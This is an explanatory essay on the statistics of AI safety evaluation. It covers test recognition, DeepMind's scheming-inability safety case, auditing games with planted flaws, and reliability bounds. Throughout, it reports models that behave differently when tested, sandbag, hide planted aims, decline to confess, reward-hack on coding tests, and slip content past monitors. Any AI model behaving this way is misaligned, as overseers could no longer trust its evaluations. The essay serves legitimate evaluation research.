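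*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalises the problem of models recognising tests. Two hypotheses about a model's alignment are normatively indistinguishable if they lead to the same probabilities for everything an evaluator can observe. The main theorem is close to the result in *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*. If two hypotheses agree on each of the finitely many interactions that the evaluator observes, no test confined to those interactions can tell them apart, because every test record is equally probable under both. The theorem assumes that a model's behaviour may depend on signs of testing, but the proof works whether or not the model can recognise a test. Santos-Grueiro describes the theorem as a conditional result, not a universal impossibility. In the odds formula, the rival hypothesis has a q of exactly 1.

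A second result is more useful to people who design tests, because it limits how differently a model can behave in tests and in real use. Suppose the two are equally likely, and let I be the information, in nats, that everything the model sees gives about which one it is in. The probability of any action can then differ between tests and real use by at most √(2I). If the clues allow a correct guess 55 per cent of the time, I is about 0.005 and the difference is at most 10 percentage points. That limit is far too loose where the harm is severe, because a model that never misbehaved in tests could still misbehave in one real case in ten. To keep the difference below one in a million, the clues would have to be so weak that they allowed a correct guess no more than about 50.00005 per cent of the time.

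A simulation in the paper shows how large the gap can be. An agent has to cross a grid containing deadly lava. The bridge has visible guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in real use. One agent always avoids the lava, while another takes a risky short cut whenever guardrails are scarce. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent, a difference well within chance. In the layouts representing real use, the first failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the second 48 per cent.

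In the same paper, Santos-Grueiro also trained a real language model, the small open model Llama-3.2-3B, to output one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced real use. It chose the right label every time on prompts it had not seen, as long as the announcement was worded exactly as in training. When the wording changed but the meaning did not, it chose correctly in only 459 of 2,880 cases. In about two thirds of cases it gave neither label, and all but one of the labels it did give were the evaluation label. The experiment proves that someone can train a model to switch behaviour in response to a testing signal, but rewording the signal broke this particular switch. Ordinary training might produce more robust switches or none at all, and the experiment gives no evidence about which is more likely.

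### Training on the test

A test can also become less severe even if the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. Suppose a model fails a test in which it can flatter a user who has made a mistake, and the developer trains it on that scenario until it passes. The training may have made the model more honest in general, or it may only have taught it how to answer in that scenario. Passing the test again can't show which happened, because the model would pass either way. If q was 0.3 before the training, it may be close to 1 afterwards. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* warns that repeatedly training on evaluations reinforces the patterns they are supposed to measure.

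A passed evaluation is better evidence of alignment when the tests were kept out of training and differ from the training scenarios in ways that matter. If a model was trained not to flatter users about their business plans, a test of whether it flatters them about their essays may be too similar to count as new. Developers also have to keep the results from influencing training indirectly, for example when a researcher sees that a model failed and adds similar examples to the next batch of training data.

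Choosing among models can have the same effect as training on the test. Suppose a developer makes 20 variants of a model with the same method and releases one that passes a test with a q of 0.1. Even if the method produces only misaligned models, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one passes, assuming their results are independent. Learning only that a variant passed therefore multiplies the odds that the method produces aligned models by just 1.14, compared with 10 for a single model tested alone. If the developer also reported that the other 19 had failed, that would be strong evidence against the method. Readers therefore need to know how many models a developer tested and how it chose which to release before they can judge how much evidence a pass provides.

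### The safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the internal use of Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that to cause severe harm through scheming, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness, meaning a working knowledge of itself and its surroundings. They then used evaluations to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities.

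In these evaluations, failing the task is the reassuring result. Here q is the probability that a model with the dangerous ability would fail anyway, either because the testers gave it poor prompts or tools or because it was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes a review of the argument by six people, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They used confirmation theory, asking for each claim whether the test results would be more expected if the claim were true than if it were false. The odds formula is based on the same comparison, but the reviewers gave their answers as five grades, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation". They did not publish numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped,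 and the main dispute was whether the tests measured the right abilities at all.

They found moderate confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak confirmation that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use. They gave the same two grades for situational awareness.

Only two of the five stealth evaluations meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. One required the model to do something covert and remove the traces, and the other required it to get prohibited content past a monitoring system. Models with little stealth ability should do badly on both, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did. A third evaluation required long-term strategic rule-breaking, but a stealthy model that was poor at planning would also have failed it. The reviewers judged that the remaining two gave weak evidence against DeepMind's claim, and that one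 of them measured persuasion more than stealth.

Nine of the eleven evaluations of situational awareness tested whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. A model that understood its situation could also fail all nine because it used tools poorly or chose not to act on what it knew.

The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found that the method forced them to look at it from different angles, but that its outputs "were not directly useful". They recommended trying the method if time permits. Their verdict seems fair for the odds formula in practice, which helps people notice when nine tests amount to only one but gives no trustworthy total when nobody knows q.

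Better evaluations would not have fixed every weakness in the safety case. Barrett and colleagues also disputed the premise that severe harm requires top human-level stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. A model with access to a similar update system might not need stealth either, so even a severe test of its stealth would not rule out that danger.

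DeepMind explained what it meant by its main claim before the review began, and the reviewers let it comment on a draft. Phuong and colleagues had already acknowledged several of the weaknesses, including sandbagging, evaluation awareness, and small, noisy comparisons with humans. They considered these important but expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and its evaluations, and wrote that the gaps reflected the state of the field. They had judged the case by the standard for deciding whether to deploy a model, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make such a decision.

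They also warned that such evidence is valid only for a limited time, because a model that becomes stealthy enough will defeat the tests meant to detect stealth. DeepMind's safety case included no way to tell when its tests had stopped working.

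## How can we measure whether a test would have found a flaw?

Researchers can estimate how often a test misses flaws by planting known flaws in a system, giving it to testers who don't know what the flaws are, and counting how many they find. The share found is the test's detection rate. If it is 80 per cent, and the flaws people worry about are as easy to find as the planted ones, a system with such a flaw has a 20 per cent chance of passing. That 20 per cent is the q in the odds formula. Researchers can't estimate q from a clean test record, because the testers may have missed a flaw or there may have been none to find.

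### Planted bugs in software

Software engineers borrowed a method from wildlife biology. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, a biologist catches some, tags them, puts them back and later catches a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch have tags, about a fifth of all the fish probably do. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, credits H. D. Mills with suggesting a similar way to estimate the number of bugs in a program, by adding marked ones to it.

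The report works through an example of this method, called error seeding. Someone adds 20 bugs to a program that already has 80. A debugger who doesn't know which are which finds 25 bugs, 6 of them seeded. Since the debugger found 30 per cent of the seeded bugs, the other 19 are presumably about 30 per cent of the program's own bugs, which gives an estimate of 63 instead of the true 80. If 5 of the 25 had been seeded, the estimate would have been exactly right, and with 4 it would have been 105. A detection rate based on only 20 planted flaws is therefore very rough, even when everything else goes well.

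The estimate also assumes that seeded and original bugs are equally hard to find. In a survey of software testing, Zhu (1997) warned that this is difficult to arrange and that seeded bugs are generally much easier to find. The debugger then finds a larger share of the seeded bugs than of the original ones, so the estimate of how many bugs remain is too low.

Mutation testing plants bugs automatically. A tool makes one small change to the code, such as replacing "<" with "≤", and saves the altered program as a "mutant". It repeats this for thousands of other changes. The mutation score is the share of mutants for which at least one test gives a different result than it gives for the original, excluding mutants that behave like the original on every input.

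Such trivial bugs are useful if the tests that catch them also catch serious ones. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) reported in *Hints on Test Data Selection* that tests which uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too, and called this the coupling effect. Mutation testing also assumes that when competent programmers get a program wrong, what they write is still close to a correct one. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues built this assumption into their *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. Nobody writes a language model's behaviour line by line, so the assumption has no obvious counterpart in AI.

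Researchers also plant bugs to compare fuzzers, which are programs that feed huge numbers of generated inputs to another program and usually watch for crashes. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of planted bug, or mutant, that a fuzzer can miss. A "stubborn" mutant goes undetected even though the fuzzer has run the altered line of code. An "immortal" mutant never causes a crash, so no fuzzer that watches only for crashes can catch it. More inputs might eventually expose a stubborn mutant, but catching an immortal one requires a way to recognise other kinds of failure.

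Planted bugs can mislead testers who assume that the original program is correct. The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) uses a short program that converts line endings between operating systems. A co-author used the program regularly and believed it was correct. They expected a certain test file to expose one of the mutants (copies with a planted bug), but the file didn't, because the original program had a real bug and failed in the same way as the mutant.

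### Do planted bugs resemble real ones?

In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) reached the opposite conclusion to Zhu. They studied a European Space Agency program with 38 known real faults, and seven small programs in which ten people had planted faults by hand, trying to make them realistic. For each program, they drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests. Mutants were about as hard to detect as the real faults, but the hand-planted faults seemed harder. However, the real and hand-planted faults were in different programs, which may explain some of the difference.

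A much larger study by Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, used 357 real faults from five Java programs and 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they took the developers' tests and added the one that exposed the fault. They counted the fault as coupled to a mutant if the larger set also caught more mutants, which was true of 73 per cent of the faults. Another 32 faults would have needed stronger or new kinds of mutation. In one of these, the programmer had searched for the first dot in a name instead of the last. For the remaining 63, more than one in six of the total, no obvious kind of mutation would have produced a coupled mutant.

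*How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults and found that only about 10 per cent of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault. This is compatible with the figure of 73 per cent, which is the share of real faults that some mutant resembles, not the share of mutants that resemble a real fault. A mutation score counts all mutants equally, so a test suite can get a high score largely by catching mutants that are little like real faults.

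How well mutants match real faults also depends on the kind of software and the purpose of the test. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) cites a study by Patterson and colleagues, which concluded that mutants may be a poor substitute for real faults when deciding which tests to run first. According to *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), standard mutants may include too many simple arithmetic or logical bugs and too few of the algorithmic bugs common in numerical code. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) made the first systematic comparison for neural networks.

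All these comparisons leave out the real faults that matter most here, the ones nobody has found. Just and colleagues started with 1,179 candidate bug fixes and kept the 357 that they could reproduce with a test and separate from other changes. Every real fault in their study was therefore one that developers had found, fixed and been able to test for. Planted bugs may resemble those faults quite well and still be a poor guide to undiscovered ones.

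### Planted flaws in AI models

A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to have a known flaw, so that they can test methods for finding such flaws. In an auditing game, investigators examine such a model without being told its flaw. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a game in 2025 with four teams and one model, whose hidden aim was to get high scores from the program that rated its answers in training. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found this aim. The fourth, which had no access to the training data, did not. Four teams are too few to establish that the lack of access was the reason. The success rate of three in four for this flaw also doesn't show how many other flaws the teams would have found.

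AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat an audit many times. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. They trained four models to show each behaviour, 56 in all. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers also trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods.

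The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, instructed to identify the planted behaviour. After questioning a model, it listed ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0 per cent with the best tool, which made the model continue many varied pieces of raw text. A stronger investigator would probably do better, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model by the standards of late 2026.

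Success rates varied widely between groups of models and between behaviours. The best tool succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on one group of models trained on documents. On the hardest group, trained on conversations, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the average success rate across tools was 22.2 per cent. Using ordinary chat, the agent identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to agree with mistaken users in only 17 of 64.

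Sometimes the agent had the evidence and still missed the flaw. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. A tool for reading the model's internal activity found features related to the inputs and outputs of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A detection rate therefore depends on the investigator as well as the tools, and a developer can't assume that its own staff would match a rate that someone else measured.

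*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included clean models, which Marks and colleagues had not done. One team prepared five models. Two deliberately underperformed on some tests, and three were benign, although two of the benign ones had harmless quirks, such as switching languages mid-reasoning. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which were which.

That team classified only one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three benign models as underperforming, with more than 90 per cent confidence, and it identified one underperforming model but missed the other, Cedar. Its report recommended deploying only Cedar. In a second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It then classified Cedar and one benign model correctly, but its confidence in its correct classification of the other underperforming model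 fell from 93 to 49 per cent, so it ended with two out of five correct.

### Turning a detection rate into odds

Suppose an audit catches a share d of misaligned models and wrongly flags a share a of aligned ones. In the odds formula, p (an aligned model's chance of passing) is then 1 − a and q is 1 − d, so a clean result multiplies the odds of alignment by

(1 − a)/(1 − d).

The table applies this to AuditBench's success rates, starting from even odds. The false-alarm rates are invented, because AuditBench did not measure any.

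| Audit | d | a | Factor for a clean result | Probability of alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% | 0 | 1.55 | 61% |
| Best tool | 58.0% | 0 | 2.38 | 70% |
| Best tool, one group trained on documents | 86.6% | 0 | 7.46 | 88% |
| Average of all tools, hardest group | 22.2% | 0 | 1.29 | 56% |
| Best tool, some false alarms | 58.0% | 30% | 1.67 | 63% |
| Best tool, many false alarms | 58.0% | 58% | 1 | 50% |

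Even with no false alarms, a clean result from the best tool raises the probability of alignment only from 50 to 70 per cent. False alarms make that increase smaller, and a clean result can even be a bad sign. In the first phase of the game that Taylor and colleagues ran, the only model the auditors cleared was misbehaving. Five models are far too few to establish a rate, so Taylor and colleagues declined to estimate one.

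The table's figure for AuditBench is also generous, because the agent could not report that a model was clean. It worked on the premise that every model had a planted behaviour, and it always had to name ten candidates, so it would have named ten for a clean model as well. The 58 per cent success rate counts the cases where the right answer was somewhere on the list. In a real audit, someone would still have to work out which of the ten suspicions, if any, was correct. Using that figure as d assumes that this person would always recognise the right answer.

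Knowing that a model has a flaw probably also changes how auditors search, because it gives them a reason to continue after a fruitless week, when they might reasonably stop with an ordinary model. A more realistic experiment would mix flawed and clean models, keep the proportions secret and allow auditors to report that they found no flaw. It would need many clean models to measure the false-alarm rate, since an audit that wrongly flags 30 per cent of clean models would still clear three out of three about a third of the time.

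Repeating an audit helps less than the average detection rate suggests. Suppose a model has one of two flaws with equal probability, the concern for animal welfare or the tendency to agree with mistaken users. At AuditBench's rates for ordinary chat, one audit has a 40 per cent chance of missing the flaw. If the results of two audits were independent, both would miss it 16 per cent of the time. The actual chance is about 27 per cent, because a flaw that the first audit missed is probably the harder one to find. For the same reason, AuditBench's averages are less precise than 896 runs with each set of tools would suggest, as those runs covered only 14 behaviours.

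### Are natural flaws harder to find?

The main objection to all these experiments is that flaws that arise by accident in training may be easier or harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small and readable part of its internal activity, so their models may be easier to audit than one whose problems emerged more diffusely. Taylor and colleagues point out that their underperforming models may have been harder to catch than models that underperform by accident, because a team trained them directly to do it. A model that reasons about its strategy in writing might reveal that strategy, or it might adapt to the investigation and become harder to catch.

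Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested part of this objection in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. They then tried to identify the quirks with four techniques that read a model's internal activity.

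The results varied greatly with the training method, even though the quirks were about equally strong. The most realistic method worked the quirk into the data from a stage of the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards, which often made it harder to find. Quirks learned by training on another model's answers were generally much harder still. Beyond that, the ranking of the methods changed with the quirk, the technique and the type of model.

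These models had only about a billion parameters, and the study tested techniques for reading a model's internal activity, so the size of the effect may not carry over to auditors who mostly ask questions. But the study is strong evidence that a detection rate measured on models trained one way can be badly wrong for models trained another way. It also suggests that the usual methods of planting flaws make these techniques look more effective than they would be on natural flaws. The study doesn't settle how hard natural flaws are to find, because even the quirks added during a realistic stage of training were planted.

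Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) asked in *How to Train Your Model Organism* whether damage from the training explains some of the variation. Planting a flaw can make a model worse at other things, such as ordinary conversation. They re-examined 19 of the models from the earlier study and found that one auditing technique, which translates internal activity into words, worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

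They also trained medical models with one of three biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, and had an AI agent audit the 163 models that had learned their bias. The agent started with ten answers that showed the bias, which gave it a considerable advantage. It did best on the race bias and worst on the age bias. Among models with the race bias, a tool that reads internal activity picked up more about the bias in those with better medical accuracy. Among models with the gender bias, it picked up less in those that had kept more of their conversational ability. Wang and colleagues stress that these are only correlations. If the correlations hold up, no single correction will convert a detection rate for planted flaws into one for natural flaws, because making a model more realistic can make its flaw easier or harder to detect.

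Sheshadri and colleagues recommend trying auditing tools on many kinds of model, since nobody knows which kind best matches the difficulty of auditing future systems. A developer could then report the lowest detection rate as well as the average. This would protect against relying on one method of planting flaws that makes them unusually easy to find, but natural flaws could still be harder to find than all the planted ones.

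To test the objection directly, researchers need detection rates for natural flaws. They could follow the example of Just and colleagues, who collected real bugs from the histories of software projects. When somebody discovers a serious flaw in a released model, the developer could give a saved copy of the model to auditors who haven't heard about the flaw, along with other models that have planted flaws of similar strength. Any AI auditors would need to have finished training before the flaw became public. The comparison would still cover only flaws that somebody eventually found.

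The Air Force report also describes a method, which it credits to M. Hyman, that needs no planted flaws. Two people search the same program separately, and the first person's discoveries serve as the tagged fish. If the first person finds 20 bugs and the second finds 25, including 5 of those 20, the second person's detection rate for real bugs is about 25 per cent. Two teams could audit a model for natural flaws in the same way and compare the result with their detection rate for planted flaws. If both teams tend to miss the same difficult flaws, their findings will overlap too much and they will overestimate their detection rate. If they search in very different ways, their findings may overlap too little and they may underestimate it. Two teams using similar methods would therefore probably get a rate that is too high. If even that rate were well below their rate for planted flaws, it would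 be good evidence that the planted flaws were too easy to find.

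## What failure rate does a clean test record support?

A clean test record can support the claim that a system fails with probability below p on inputs drawn from a stated operational profile, but it cannot prove that the system never fails. An operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs the system will receive in use. For a chatbot, it would include what share of conversations are about medicine, how long conversations last and how many users are trying to misuse the model.

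Suppose testers draw n inputs from the profile independently, and the system passes on all of them. If its failure rate were p, the chance of a clean record would be (1 − p)^n. At 95 per cent confidence, the testers rule out every rate that would make this chance 5 per cent or less:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the condition becomes np ≥ 3. The testers can therefore rule out rates of about 3/n or more. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

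| Clean tests | Failure rate still open at 95% confidence | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion uses a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower than these limits. One failure in n tests raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so testers need about 58 per cent more tests to support the same claim.

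The 95 per cent means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean record (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). It is not the probability that this system meets the limit. The uniform prior behind Laplace's rule does make that probability about 95 per cent, but other priors give different answers.

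### A million years of testing

Two 1993 papers applied this kind of arithmetic to software that people's lives depend on. Civil aviation required less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) pointed out that this requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that barely met it would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

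*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see it fail. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years.

Testers are unlikely to avoid the wait by fixing bugs as they find them and extrapolating the improvement, because frequent faults show up early and the ones that remain are rare. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment in which a program's failure rate fell to 0.08 per cent of inputs after six fixes. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation standard after 23 fixes, but finding the twenty-third bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in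 which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

Testing time depends on how often the system handles an input. Suppose each test takes a tenth of a second. Butler and Finelli's figure of 1.14 million years then applies to a system that handles ten inputs a second, while a system that handles one input a month would need only 16 days of testing to meet the same standard.

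In general, ruling out a rate of one failure in N uses takes about 3N clean tests. For a chatbot with a billion uses a day, three billion tests would take about as much computing as three days of ordinary service, which a large developer could afford. But someone would also have to collect three billion representative inputs and judge the replies correctly. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that cheaper computing had made very extensive testing feasible, which made doubts about the test equipment and how failures are judged more important. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, although other writers had credited them with figures such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget.

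### Adding evidence from before the tests

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian methods can combine that knowledge with the test record. But Bayes' theorem needs a complete prior, a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody has evidence that detailed. Zhao and colleagues warn that choosing a convenient prior adds unjustified assumptions, which can strongly affect the result when the tests produce few or no failures.

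In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 80 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most one in a million". Many priors fit this statement. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes how the method updates all of them on the test results and reports the least favourable answer.

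Let θ be the assessor's confidence, before testing, that the failure rate is at most ε, and let p be the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. After n clean tests, the least favourable prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest just above p, where an unacceptable system is most likely to pass. The assessor can then claim that the rate is at most p with a probability of at least

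θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

If the assessor's initial confidence θ is 80 per cent, ε is one in a million and p is one in 10,000, about 16,000 clean tests raise this probability to 95 per cent, compared with 30,000 under the 3/n rule. The assessor needs about 7,500 tests if θ is 90 per cent, but almost 30,000 if it is 50 per cent.

The reduction in testing is too small to make very high reliability easy to demonstrate. An assessor who is already 94 per cent confident that a system fails at most once in ten billion uses would need about 214 million clean tests to become 95 per cent confident that it fails at most once in a billion. Nearly all the confidence has to come from sources other than the tests, as Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993.

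Some of the evidence for a self-driving car's safety could come from a simple subsystem that stops the car and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. A developer's record of earlier successes is weaker evidence. If a method has produced ten acceptable systems out of ten, Laplace's rule gives only a 92 per cent chance that the next will be acceptable, even if all eleven are alike. The record is weaker still as evidence for a new AI model that is much more capable than the previous ten, because the new model is not very similar to them.

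### What the bound takes for granted

The 3/n bound assumes independent tests, a correct judge, an unchanged system and inputs that match the operational profile. If any of these is false, the real limit may be much higher.

Suppose a developer reports 10,000 clean tests, made up of 100 prompts run 100 times each. If failures depend mostly on the prompt, the developer has effectively run only 100 tests, and as many as 3 per cent of prompts could still cause failures. This dependence can be strong. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave models many versions of the same school maths problems with different names and numbers. In one problem about coloured balls, the fraction 2/7 appeared in about 82 per cent of one model's failures.

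*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends the worst-case method to tests that may not be independent. For such tests, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that further passes can eventually reduce an assessor's confidence when the prior evidence is weak.

Suppose, for example, that an assessor is 90 per cent confident that a system fails independently once in a million uses. The only alternative is that the system has a hidden setting that makes it fail on every input when on. The setting is equally likely to be on or off, and it doesn't change during testing. The first pass rules out the setting being on, which raises the assessor's confidence to about 95 per cent. Further passes lower it, because a system with the setting off never fails, while one with independent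 failures would probably fail at least once in five million tests. After five million passes, the assessor's confidence is down to about 11 per cent.

An imperfect judge also weakens the bound. If the judge notices only half of all failures, 10,000 apparent passes cannot rule out a failure rate of 6 in 10,000. If it never recognises some kind of failure, the passes set no limit on how often that kind occurs. Even correct judgements can be too coarse if they don't distinguish between kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that decides whether to override a self-driving car's planned move. The monitor can fail by overriding a safe move or by allowing a dangerous one. They found that data recording only that the monitor failed can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions,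 even when assessors try to use the data cautiously. A chatbot log that counts needless refusals and dangerous answers together has the same defect.

The bound applies only to the version the developer tested. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault and make a system worse by any amount. Without further assumptions, each update resets n to zero. Zhao and colleagues let assessors carry some confidence over to the new version if they have evidence about how the two versions' failure rates are related. Developers can also release a system in stages, which limits the damage while a record builds up.

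Matching the operational profile is difficult because a system's failure rate depends on how it is used. Suppose a model fails on one medical question in 1,000 and never fails on anything else. If 1 per cent of questions are medical, its overall failure rate is one in 100,000, but if 20 per cent are, it is one in 5,000. Even with the same questions, a test may not match real use if the model behaves differently when tested.

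OpenAI's deployment simulation, which replays past conversations with a new model, is an unusually direct attempt to sample from a real profile. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), its predicted rates of misbehaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

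Differences between the simulation and the real service caused most of the largest errors, and OpenAI expects to reduce them. Errors caused by changes in what people ask will be harder to remove. The sample also left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data for improving models. OpenAI says the method can detect behaviours only if they occur at least about once in 200,000 messages, so it still relies on other tests for rarer dangers.

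### When someone searches for the worst input

An average failure rate is the wrong measure of safety against an attacker, who chooses inputs because they cause failures. Suppose a model fails on one ordinary prompt in a billion. Anyone who finds such a prompt can send it repeatedly or post it online for others to use. For those people the failure rate may be close to 100 per cent, even though the developer's estimate for ordinary use is correct.

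Developers could include known attacks in the operational profile, but attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working. Attackers can also succeed with an unreliable prompt. If a prompt gets a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries on average, an attacker who tries it 5,000 times has a more than 99 per cent chance of getting at least one.

A better measure of security is how much effort it takes to find an input that works. Red-teaming provides some evidence of that effort, but it does not provide a failure rate. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that automated red-teaming shifts the mix of prompts towards those that cause failures, so the share of prompts that cause a failure in red-teaming is weak evidence of how common failures are in ordinary use.

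### Forecasting failures that tests have not reached

The 3/n bound uses only whether the system passed each test. Researchers can learn more by measuring how close it came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this with a query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's reply to it will show the unwanted behaviour. Two queries may both get safe replies in a test even though one has a 1 in 100 chance of a harmful reply and the other a 1 in 100 million chance.

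The method ranks the test queries by this probability p and converts each p to a score, −log(−log p). It then plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such scores are, fits a straight line, and extends the line to rarer queries. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−8, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The exponent halves when queries are ten times rarer. If that continues, one query in 10,000 will have a probability of at least 10^−2, and one in 100,000 will have at least 10^−1. A developer who has tested only 1,000 queries then has reason to expect that the worst query in 100,000 will elicit the behavior about once in ten tries.

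Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with queries asking for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and it was too low 34 per cent of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out replies that give the same instructions in other words. A smaller test sampled whole replies and searched them for a keyword. In 75 per cent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

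That accuracy is useful for an early warning, but the experiments extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. Test and deployment queries also came from the same distribution, and the experiments did not include attackers who adapt to the model.

In a later study, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecasts on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated the highest probability for all eleven models, which made the models look safer than they were. Such forecasts can fail when a rare kind of prompt, absent from the test set, is much riskier than the common kinds. If the model's behaviour on common prompts carries little information about the rare ones, no way of extrapolating from the test results will help.

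Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, and train the model so that forecasts from the test set match results in the simulated deployment. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this reduced the average squared forecast error on new tasks by a factor of about 60. For a small model on the toxic prompts, the typical improvement was a factor of 3.3. The training set still has to contain the rare kinds of input, so this method gives no direct evidence about kinds that nobody has collected.

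Other methods deliberately look for failures, then correct the estimated failure rate for having done so. In importance sampling, a tester who draws some kind of input 100 times as often as it occurs in use counts each failure on it as a hundredth of a failure. Ordinary sampling needs around ten million tests to estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10 per cent. Kim and colleagues used importance sampling to concentrate on the versions of each maths problem that a model tended to get wrong, which reduced the number of model runs needed by a factor of up to 156. But they left out cases with too few failures for a reliable estimate, and most of the error rates they measured were between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. Maths problems also have known answers to check against. If a failure is severe, such as an agent destroying data, causing it many times in order to count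 it may be dangerous.

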